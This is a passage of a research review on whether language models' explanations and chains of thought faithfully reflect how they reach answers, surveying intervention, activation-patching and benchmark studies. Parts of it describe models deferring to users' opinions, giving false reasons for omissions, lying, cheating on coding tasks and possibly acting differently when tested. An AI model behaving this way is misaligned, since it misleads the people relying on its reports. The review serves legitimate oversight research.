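Three further checks remove claims with a vague mechanism, claims whose effect doesn't recur when another agent makes the same edit, and claims based on edits that changed more than one thing. The last check removed about 10% of the claims. This is a rough published figure for something similar to the probability that the automatic editor spoils its edits, which we had to invent in the loan example. But the figure depends on a language model's judgement, and other editors may be better or worse.

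An investigation costs $1 to $2 in fees for Claude, not counting the cost of running the model under study. Cheaper investigators can do it for less than a tenth of that. So a bank could afford to investigate any disputed decision, even if it couldn't investigate every application.

CHIVE tests rival hypotheses, repeats its measurements and checks its edits, as diagnosis would require. But the investigator chooses experiments by its own judgement, not by calculating which would be most informative, and it doesn't aim to test whether the model's stated reasons are true. Its experiments can still undermine those reasons. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and cited the show's popularity in its chain of thought. When the investigator moved the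 show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Moving the show didn't change its popularity, so popularity can't have been the whole reason.

### Predicting the result of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether various tools help a reader predict a model's behaviour. The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, receives a conversation and a claim about an edit, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Its score (AUROC) is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

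Opus scored 0.814 on claims about Gemma from the conversation alone. When it also had one of three tools that describe a network's activations in words, it scored 0.808, 0.810 or 0.812, depending on the tool. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and two of them clearly made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions worse.

The tools usually identified both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. In one case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. One tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would make no difference.

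Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They did not let the tools alter the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. They don't know how high a score is possible without running the experiment. Nobody needs to predict the result of an edit they can make, so the test is only a stand-in for cases where no clean edit is available, such as determining whether a model behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested.

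Karvonen and colleagues gave five reader models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, the explanations that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B wrote of their own behaviour, and the readers' predictions didn't improve either. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did find gains, perhaps because its models explained yes-or-no decisions about short profiles. CHIVE selects behaviour that a capable model found surprising, so a good explanation has to name a cause that readers wouldn't expect. Self-explanations may therefore be least helpful for the behaviour that users find most puzzling.

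### Training models to give predictive explanations

Readers' predictions can also serve as a training signal. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) have a model answer an original question and an edited one. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought for the original question and predicts the answer to the edited one. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought, for up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the chains of thought that led to correct predictions more likely and those that misled the simulator less likely.

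In one setting, the original question contains a planted cue and the edit removes it. After training, gpt-oss-120b considered whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut. The model judged that it was wrong but wrote that it would answer "No" to match the user's opinion. It still gave in to the user, but readers could now see that it had.

In the other setting, a language model generates varied questions related to the original. Training improved the score by about 35 points with cues, but by only about 2 points with these general questions. The two scores are measured differently. The score for cues combines how often the simulator detects a cue's influence with how often it avoids a false alarm. On one dataset, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The score for general questions is accuracy, which was already above 70% and had less room to improve.

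Better chains of thought explain only part of the small gain on general questions. On two of the four datasets, training made the model's answers more consistent, so the simulator predicted them better even without the chain of thought. On the other two, the benefit of reading the chain of thought grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3 points.

The method also worked poorly for cues that count against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The score rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between cued and general questions.

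Training on CHIVE's more varied experiments generalised better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both models improved on new investigations, on conversations from a different source and on planted cues, which they had not seen in training. They did about as well on the new investigations as Opus 4.8, which only read the conversations and had no such training.

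Training the same models to write full explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations confidently named specific edits and were often wrong.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A diagnosis starts with hypotheses about what produced an answer, and the model's own explanation is an obvious source of them. It is a better source than others if the model has privileged access, meaning that it can use information about its own workings that an equally trained outsider cannot. The usual test is to train two models on the same data about one of them, then compare how well each predicts that model's behaviour.

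Binder, Chua and colleagues ran this test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They found that models predicted their own answers better than other models did, but found no such advantage in a setting with planted cues. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models may differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so one could predict better for reasons unrelated to introspection. Running the test in both directions partly answers this objection, because a model that is just a better predictor should also do better when the other model is the target.

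A model could also predict its answer to a new question by working out the answer. That would give it an advantage over an outsider, but it would not show that the model can identify its reasons for that answer.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe what patterns in a network's activations represent, and to predict what happens when someone replaces an activation or deletes part of the input. Each model generally explained itself better than other models explained it. At describing patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76 out of 100, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B and 74 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

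But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77, slightly more than the model itself. The researchers fed each pattern directly into the model that had to describe it, and a model that represents information similarly to Llama-3.1-8B should be able to interpret the pattern more easily. Much of the advantage may therefore come from similarity rather than self-knowledge.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared each model's own explanations with those of a model from another family that had given the same answer. Readers predicted a model better with its own explanations, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

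Across the five families, the substitute explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them were explaining their own answers. The remaining tenth could come from introspection. Mayne and colleagues also suggest that models may have learned some facts about themselves in training. Some models could also draw on their earlier reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models had an advantage without any.

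Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 24,000 of CHIVE's claims about each model, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. In both directions, the outsider predicted the effects of edits equally well. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for the same two models with planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or the models may need more data to learn to predict such varied behaviour before any inside information helps.

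Another possibility is that planted cues make self-prediction easy, because the model can answer the question again without the cue. Predicting how often an odd behaviour would occur in 30 long responses is much harder. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Binder and colleagues found no advantage with cues either.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the largest advantage. The researchers added an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B, a separate role that answers questions about the assistant and uses the same network. They trained the observer to predict the assistant's responses and to describe responses shaped by hidden instructions. It then detected problems such as lying, deferring to the user's opinion, and cheating on programming tasks with an average AUROC of 0.907. Two larger models with the same training, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, scored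 0.684 and 0.647.

This gap probably overstates the value of privileged access. GLM-5.3, an outside model without this training, scored 0.828 by reading the conversations. In some of the conversations, the assistant falsely claimed to be human or to have run code. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on these, whereas Inkling-Small and Nemotron scored between 0.52 and 0.63 in the listed training runs, not much better than guessing. The training may not have worked properly for these two models, which would make them poor examples of an equally trained outsider.

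The observer still outperformed GLM-5.3 by 0.079, but its training may account for some of the difference. The researchers also leave open whether the observer introspects or has simply learned to predict the assistant's behaviour.

Even without privileged access, good hypotheses may not be hard to find, though it is harder to work out which one is right. Karvonen and colleagues described four puzzling behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without revealing the causes, which other researchers had identified with an activation-reading tool. For every behaviour, each model named the reported cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always guess roughly the right cause of an unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts.

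## Can the reasoning text and the network's activations be probed?

When the circuit's output F was wrong, the engineer could measure X, Y or Z, which lie between the inputs and the outputs. In a language model, an experimenter can look for intermediate results in the reasoning that the model writes before it answers and in the activations inside the network. Testing a claim about the model's steps requires at least one of these, because two procedures can take different steps and still give the same answer to every question.

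### Same answers, different steps

Suppose that two programs reject loan applicants whose rent is more than 40% of their income:

- The *share program* divides the rent by the income and rejects if the result is over 40%.
- The *cap program* works out 40% of the income and rejects if the rent is higher than that.

Suppose an applicant earns £1,500 a month and pays £900 in rent. The share program calculates that rent is 60% of income, the cap program calculates a maximum rent of £600, and both reject the application. The two programs give the same decision on every application, so no edit to an application can tell them apart. But the explanation "rent takes 60% of the income, which is over the limit" is true only of the share program, because the cap program never calculates a percentage.

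An experimenter who can read and replace the intermediate value needs only one experiment to tell the two programs apart. Suppose a second applicant earns £3,000 and pays £1,800 in rent. The experimenter runs each program on the first applicant, but swaps in the intermediate value that the program computed for the second. The share program still rejects the first applicant, because 60% replaces 60%. The cap program now approves, because the cap rises from £600 to £1,200 and the first applicant's rent is £900.

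A programmer can find the intermediate value by reading the code, but in a language model someone has to work out whether it exists and where it is.

### Editing the written reasoning

The written reasoning is easier to access than the activations. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) introduced four tests that alter this text. Each checks for a different way the text could mislead a reader.

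- *Truncation.* Cut the text off after a sentence and ask for the answer at once. If the answer is already the final one, the model may have settled on it before writing the rest.
- *Mistakes.* Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring the text.
- *Filler.* Replace the text with rows of dots. If dots help as much as reasoning does, the benefit comes from the extra computation and not from the words.
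- *Paraphrasing.* Have another model reword the text. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried information that readers can't see.

In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those people owned at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

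The model did not always depend on its reasoning this much. In the table, the truncation score is roughly the share of cuts after which the model's answer differed from its final one:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Truncation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
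| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

Reasoning hardly improved accuracy on LogiQA but often changed the answer, so a model can depend on reasoning that barely helps it. Filler text did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference. Larger models often depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion.

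### Longer reasoning, and models that correct it

The reasoning in that study averaged four sentences. Reasoning models write far more, and much of it may come after their answer is fixed. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three such models answer after every sentence and recorded their confidence. They kept only cases in which reasoning had clearly helped. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, well before the end. Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models then kept writing checks and doubts, but the answer no longer changed. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls steps that barely affect the answer "decorative".

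Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. The comparison is uneven because they deleted the later text when they altered the earlier part, which left the model no chance to detect the errors. Changing half of the numbers in the later text still altered the answer in 28% of runs.

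Reasoning models usually notice errors when given the chance. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine models partway through problems they could solve and inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered. After a passage about slavery appeared in the middle of an arithmetic problem, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that its problem was about a two-digit number, and returned to it. Its answer stayed the same because it had read and rejected the inserted text, not because it had ignored it.

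Paraphrasing, which had seemed harmless in 2023, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although accuracy stayed high. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check". The models continued in the more confident style, often wrote much less, and caught fewer of their own mistakes. An experimenter therefore can't assume that paraphrasing changes only the wording.

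Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that the difficulty of the task also affects how often an error in the reasoning leads to a wrong answer. They inserted an error into correct reasoning by Gemma-2-9B and made the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between these tasks, so Jia and Mu also compared errors of the same kind. Numerical errors led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic, and errors in words did so in 6.5% of cases on school mathematics.

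When the answer stayed correct, it was hard to tell whether the model had ignored the error or corrected it. Jia and Mu used a language model as a judge and tried four versions of its instructions. The share of these cases that the judge labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the version. Two people who labelled 500 of the continuations agreed with each other 97.4% of the time, which suggests that people can make the distinction, but their agreed labels matched the study's main labels in only 76% of cases.

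### Influencing the answer is not describing the computation

Zaman and Srivastava use a version of the filler test that replaces the whole chain of thought with a single ellipsis. They count the text as faithful if the answer changes, but a change shows only that the text affected the answer. Jia and Mu explicitly distinguish this from whether the text describes the network's computation, which they do not test.

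Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem along with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine was 0.8 and used this to arrive at 4. An analysis of the network indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Changing the 0.8 in the text might well have changed the answer, so this step could pass a test of influence even though the text was wrong about where the 0.8 came from.

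*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to treat a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader. Rough notes can work this way, helping the writer reach a result without recording how each line came about. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* notes that text can contain everything needed to work out the answer even if the model took its answer directly from the prompt.

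Explanations written afterwards can also misreport the influence of the reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. More than 99% of the lists included the expected item, which was Einstein in this example. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's private reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out. The sentence also included a reason, either absurd (hatred of humans) or mild (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name). The share of lists that included the expected item fell by 56 to 93 percentage points.

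When the researchers asked why Einstein was missing, the models disclosed the absurd reason in 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model, and the mild reason in 14% to 71%. Otherwise they gave unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover diverse fields. Most of the explanations were therefore wrong about the cause of the omission, which was known. The models had not written the inserted sentences themselves, so we can't infer from this experiment how often their own reasoning has this much influence.

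Lanham and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had no separate way to find out how the model actually reached its answers, so they could not know whether the reasoning text described that process.

### Patching activations

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching changes some of these numbers to find out what depends on them. The experimenter runs the network on one input and saves the activations at a chosen place. They then run it on another input, replace the activations at that place with the saved ones, and let the network continue. The experimenter used this method on the two loan programs, and it can also test whether a model uses "Texas" as a step on the way to "Austin".

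Patching can test a whole account of how a network works. Suppose the account is that the model computes rent as a share of income and compares it with a limit. This account is a causal abstraction of the network if we can match each quantity in it to some part of the network, and changing that part always has the effect on the output that the account predicts. Patching in the share from an applicant who spends 30% of their income on rent should turn a rejection into an approval. Patching in a 60% share should leave the rejection in place, even if the two applicants have quite different incomes.

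A correct causal abstraction is what Barez and colleagues mean by the simplified causal account that a faithful explanation should give.

Some researchers look inside the network for concepts instead of exact quantities. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies internal concepts that are active both when a model reasons in writing and when it answers directly. It then removes them and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. Some of the concepts whose removal lowered that probability did not appear in the written reasoning.

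### NeuroFaith: from a named concept to its representation

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to pick out the concepts that a post-hoc explanation names as important. They then look for each concept in the network that gave the answer, using a different test for each of two kinds of task. The faithfulness score is the proportion of named concepts that pass.

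In the first, models answered two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The explanation should name Ingmar Bergman, who links the film to Sweden. The researchers put activations from the question into a separate prompt and asked the model what they represented. They counted the explanation as faithful if the model's answer included the name given in the explanation.

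The largest model, Gemma-2-27B, answered 22.3% of these questions correctly. Its explanations counted as faithful for 68.8% of a sample of correct answers and 60.2% of a sample of wrong ones. For 15.3% of the correct answers, the explanation named the right link but the researchers found no trace of it in the activations. The model may have recalled the answer directly and filled in the link afterwards. But the researchers read the activations for only one token, at seven layers, so they could have missed the link.

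This test shows at most that the concept was present, not that the model used it. The second task, sorting news articles and contract clauses into categories, did involve an intervention. To represent a concept such as "financial markets", the researchers took the average activations for texts that contain the concept and subtracted the average for texts that don't. The result is a direction, c, in the space of possible activations. They then removed more and more of it from the activations h:

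h′ = h − λc, with λ rising from 0 to 1

They fitted a straight line to the probability of the model's answer as λ increased. If the concept supported the answer, the probability should fall. (The printed formula counts a concept as important if the line rises, so a minus sign seems to be missing.)

Explanations of Gemma-2-9B's correct answers scored 96% on news articles but 56% on contract clauses. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 87% and 95%. Larger Gemma models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones. The score covers only the concepts an explanation names, so an explanation could score 100% and still leave out the main cause. Removing an unrelated direction might also lower the probability, and the score doesn't subtract that effect.

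### Does the explanation use the cue?

Eftekharizadeh's *What Would Falsify It?* concerns this need for a comparison. It uses the planted cue described earlier, an expert's endorsement of a wrong option. The cue moved three models' answers by 64 to 68 percentage points but seldom appeared in their explanations.

A model might leave out the cue because the network doesn't use it when writing the explanation, or because the network uses it without naming it. The text looks the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh fixed the answer at the option the cue named, asked the model to explain it, and measured the probabilities for the explanation's first token. Changing the cue to a different wrong option shifts these probabilities. An edit to the activations scores 1 if it shifts the probabilities as far and in the same direction as changing the cue does, and 0 if it has no such effect.

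Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a network uses a piece of information. Eftekharizadeh paired each with a control that keeps the procedure as similar as possible but removes information about which option the cue named.

- *A few components of the network account for most of an effect.* The control is a random set of components of the same type from the same layers. On one set of questions, the top components had 2.4 times the effect of the random ones. On an independent set the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2, and the effect was also too small compared with its variation.
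- *Patching activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation.* The patch shifted the measurement by 0.194. The control was a patch from a run in which the cue named a different option, and it shifted the measurement by 0.189. Nearly all of the change therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the cue had named.
- *The activations reveal which option the cue named.* A set of directions in the activations predicted the differences between cues very well, accounting for 94% to 97% of the variation on new questions. One control was a random direction with similar statistical properties. For the other, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that recorded which option each cue had named, then fitted directions in the same way.

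The first two methods failed during development, so only the third reached a final test in all three models. Eftekharizadeh either erased the part of the activations along the fitted direction or replaced it with the value it would have had under the other cue. The edit passed only if its effect was clearly different from zero and a control edit reproduced clearly less than half of that effect. Eftekharizadeh set these rules before looking at the test results.

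None of the three models passed. In Qwen3-1.7B, the edits had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacement had a detectable effect, but only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B had 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. This was the largest effect in the study, and clearly larger than that of erasing a random direction. But directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it. They came from the same differences between activations, so they could pick up whatever those differences had in common, even though the labels no longer matched the options the cues had named. With only the random-direction control, the effect would have looked like a small but genuine sign that the explanation used the cue.

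A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass when Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue information, but there are three reasons to doubt the result. The effect was about 0.05% as large as the effect of changing the cue. The edit along the cue direction was also roughly three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the random one, so its greater effect may be due to its size. When Eftekharizadeh erased the directions instead, the edits were of similar size and the cue direction had no clear effect.

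The other reason applies to all four models. The answer stayed fixed while the cue changed, so the expert agreed with it under one cue and disagreed with it under the other. An effect could reflect this disagreement rather than the option the expert named.

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that each kind of evidence can look favourable even when it gives no good reason to think the explanation depends on the cue. The explanations may still use the cue. The edits changed one direction at one position, in the layer where the cue was easiest to read. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, this was the second or third layer, close to the original words, and the network may use the information elsewhere. On some questions, the model also had to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

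### What an internal measurement takes for granted

De Kleer and Williams assumed that measuring a circuit doesn't change it. Copying a network's activations doesn't change the network either, but it shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. Jia and Mu trained simple classifiers that could often predict from the activations whether a model would follow an inserted error. Pushing the activations in the corresponding direction did not change the model's behaviour, though a more elaborate version of this intervention changed it in about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error. In the CHIVE study, tools for reading activations did not improve predictions of the model's behaviour.

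To find out whether a network uses some information, an experimenter has to change it, which a voltmeter never does to a voltage. The prediction then depends on further auxiliary assumptions. Take the earlier claim D, that the model decided on the loan by comparing the rent's share of the income with the limit. If someone patches in a share of 30%, the model should approve, provided that:

- L: the patched activations are where the network represents the share.
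- P: the patch changed nothing else that matters.
- O: the network does not recover the original share from another place.

If the model still rejects, the conflict is {D, L, P, O}, so blaming D alone would be premature. An approval is not conclusive either, because the patch may favour approval for an unrelated reason or work through a route that the network does not normally use. Eftekharizadeh cites a study by Makelov and colleagues that found an effect of the second kind.

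Further experiments can test some of these assumptions. To check L, the experimenter could apply the same patch and prompt the model for the share instead of a decision. If its answer is now 30%, the patch probably reached the right place, and it counts more heavily against D if the model still rejects the applicant. To check whether patching itself makes approval more likely, the experimenter could use activations from a different applicant who also spends 60% of their income on rent. If the model approves after that patch too, the first approval was not good evidence for D.

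## How do we know that a faithfulness test measures faithfulness?

To check a faithfulness test, we need explanations we already know are true or false. These are hard to find because we ask for explanations when we don't know how the model reached its answer. Planted cues help only partly, because the experimenter knows that the cue changed the answer but not whether the other reasons in the explanation also contributed.

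In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) constructed cases where the reason for a model's answer is known. Their benchmark, Causal Diagnosticity, gives two copies of a model different facts that lead to the same answer. An explanation that cites one of these facts should be true of the copy given that fact and false of the other.

### Same answer, different facts

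An ordinary model answers "Yes" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. Zaman and Srivastava give one copy of the model the false fact that she is a researcher, and another the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should now answer "No". For the first copy, "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is a faithful explanation and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" is an unfaithful one. A good faithfulness test of the first copy should score the "researcher" explanation higher.

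The diagnosticity D of a test F is the share of such pairs that it ranks correctly, with half a point for a tie:

D(F) = (1/|Z|) Σ d(u, v)

- Z is the set of pairs and |Z| is their number. The sum runs over all of them.
- u is the faithful explanation in a pair and v is the unfaithful one.
- d(u, v) is 1 if F gives u the higher score, 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0 if v scores higher.

A test that assigns scores at random has an expected diagnosticity of 0.5. The benchmark has four tasks:

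- *Fact-checking.* These are questions like the one about Rihanna.
- *Analogy.* The model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". One copy receives the false fact that Lyon is the capital of France. It can still answer "France" because Paris is a French city, but not because Paris is the capital.
- *Counting.* The model counts the fruits among an apple, a dog and a grape. One copy receives the false facts that the dog is a fruit and the apple an animal, so both copies should answer 2.
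- *Multi-step reasoning.* The model decides whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood, who has 7. Baldwin has 3 children according to one copy's facts and 4 according to the other's, so both should answer "No".

### How the tests ranked

Zaman and Srivastava used the benchmark to evaluate six tests. Four of them alter the chain of thought by replacing it with filler, truncating it, adding mistakes or paraphrasing it. The researchers measured how far each change lowered the probability of the answer, not just whether the answer changed.

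Another test was simulatability. The last was CC-SHAP, which *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) had proposed. CC-SHAP hides random combinations of input words to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer and, separately, to the explanation. The score is high if the same words matter for both.

The table gives each test's diagnosticity for Gemma-2-9B and then for Qwen2.5-7B. The tests are ordered by their results in pairwise comparisons across all tasks.

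| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.893 / 0.828 | 0.810 / 0.561 | 0.843 / 0.630 | 0.585 / 0.682 |
| Truncation | 0.838 / 0.756 | 0.859 / 0.534 | 0.724 / 0.566 | 0.435 / 0.468 |
| Mistakes | 0.427 / 0.534 | 0.639 / 0.590 | 0.579 / 0.614 | 0.402 / 0.542 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.598 / 0.559 | 0.939 / 0.318 | 0.506 / 0.539 | 0.488 / 0.442 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.525 / 0.556 | 0.430 / 0.535 | 0.385 / 0.425 | 0.525 / 0.448 |
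| Simulatability | 0.507 / 0.501 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.500 / 0.499 | 0.512 / 0.502 |

Filler was the only test that did significantly better than chance on every task with both models, though its score ranged from 0.561 to 0.893. No other test was reliably better than chance on multi-step reasoning.

Simulatability did badly partly because of the benchmark's design. The observer had to predict the answer to the original question, and both explanations in a pair imply the same answer, so the observer usually did equally well with either. The poor result is therefore not evidence against studies that ask observers to predict answers to related questions.

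The way a test records its result also matters. When the filler test recorded only whether the answer changed, its diagnosticity on fact-checking with Qwen fell from 0.828 to 0.500. In an earlier preprint of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava gave no credit for ties, and that yes-or-no version scored 0.008. Nearly all the pairs must therefore have been ties, in which the test gave the same verdict on the true explanation and the false one.

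The preprint was also more pessimistic than the final paper, concluding that all the tests often failed to beat chance. It gave filler a score of 0.280 on fact-checking with Gemma, where the final paper gives 0.893. Half points for ties could have raised 0.280 to 0.64 at most, so something else must have changed too. The final paper notes that results depend heavily on whether a rise in the answer's probability counts the same as a fall, which may explain the rest of the difference. The benchmark is not yet a firm standard, because its results can change this much with the scoring rules.

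### Is an edited model a fair stand-in?

Zaman and Srivastava describe their method as editing a model's knowledge, but in the main experiments they put the new fact in the prompt and didn't change the network's parameters. They also tried MEMIT, a program that does change them. The choice between the two made no significant difference to the tests' scores, except on fact-checking.

Either kind of edit can fail, so the researchers checked the edits by comparing how predictable the two explanations were for each copy, on the theory that a faithful one should be more predictable. Nearly all the fact-checking pairs passed, but fewer than half of the analogy pairs did, perhaps because the models had learned the real capitals too well. The researchers therefore call the analogy results unreliable, including CC-SHAP's 0.939, the highest score in the table.

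Passing this check is weak evidence when the new fact is in the prompt. The faithful explanation repeats the prompt and the unfaithful one contradicts it, so the faithful one would be less surprising no matter how the network reached its answer.

The filler test may benefit from the same thing. Suppose the probability of "No" is 0.95 with the "researcher" explanation, 0.85 with the "lawyer" explanation and 0.70 with dots in place of either. Replacing the explanations with dots lowers the probability by 0.25 and 0.15, so the test ranks the pair correctly. But the 0.70 is the same for both explanations, so the ranking depends only on which one makes the answer more probable. An explanation that agrees with the prompt could make the answer more probable even if the network had never used the fact.

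The false explanations also differ from most false explanations in practice, because each contradicts a fact that the experimenter has just supplied. When GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, it cited age and skills that were in the text, but gender had influenced the choice. A test could do well on the Rihanna pairs and still fail to detect an explanation that cites a true fact that made no difference to the model's answer.

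The researchers also wrote most of the explanations themselves to fit the edits, because a model might not mention the new fact. When they let Qwen explain itself, its explanations for analogies and counting often didn't reflect the edits. The tests' scores were generally lower with these explanations, though not significantly.

The benchmark also can't assess tests that need a new explanation after each edit, such as word insertion and similar tests of whether explanations mention what changed the answer.

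### Agreeing with itself

An experimenter can change an input or a chain of thought and check whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the network might use different parameters to answer and to explain, and still produce outputs that agree.

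The objection is sound for claims about steps. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that faithfulness tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two rent programs described earlier are a counterexample because they always make the same decision but calculate different things. Conversely, a language model can give two different answers to the same prompt.

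The objection is weaker for claims about behaviour. Raising an applicant's income directly tests whether the model would have approved the applicant with a higher income. The experimenter still has to trust the edit, but doesn't need to know what happened inside the network.

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On e-SNLI, the sentence-pair task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% for a cue-mention test to 65% for a word-insertion test. Some of this spread is because the word-insertion test examines explanations written after the answer, while the cue-mention test examines chains of thought.

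The results for GPT-2, an old and weak model, show how little a score can mean. On the same task, all of its chains of thought passed the cue and paraphrasing tests, and none passed the truncation, filler or mistake tests. GPT-2's answers were insensitive to the changes, so it passed the tests that reward a stable answer and failed the rest, which reward a changed one.

CC-SHAP avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a changed answer. But Parcalabescu and Frank concede that it, too, measures self-consistency, since two similar sets of important words don't show that the network used them in the same way.

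### Is self-consistency enough?

One could reply with an argument from Pres and colleagues, who want developers to train models for self-consistency. They classify tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness as consistency tests and don't see this as a defect. They argue that if a model has to match its own descriptions across a rich enough set of inputs, a deceptive strategy becomes harder to keep up and easier for an auditor to notice.

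*Self-CTRL* (2026), which presents a training method of this kind, likewise judges an explanation by whether it helps predict the model's behaviour. A model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb" has a poor policy, but an accurate statement of that policy would let an auditor see where the model refuses too much or too little.

This is a good answer for someone who wants to know what a model will do, but it doesn't help tell the two rent programs apart. Pres and colleagues also propose checking a model's statements against the effects of patching its activations, which could distinguish the programs. But that check goes beyond comparing outputs on different prompts, so by proposing it they partly concede Parcalabescu and Frank's point.

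Pres and colleagues accept that consistency between behaviour and explanation does not guarantee honesty, and that a model could follow a "coherent yet unfaithful" policy. Training a model to do well on a consistency test also makes a good score weaker evidence of anything else, because the model may have learned only what that test rewards.

### Does the explanation contain enough information?

Another approach tests whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to account for the output. Researchers first tested this for explanations that list the most important words in an input. The standard method deletes all the other words and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

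*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) objects that the fragments left after deleting words are unlike the inputs a model has learned to handle. *ICE* (2026) adds that deletion can weaken any prediction, even one that did not rely on the deleted words, and that a raw score means little unless it is compared with the score for random words. In its example, the words one method picked did worse than random words in every trial.

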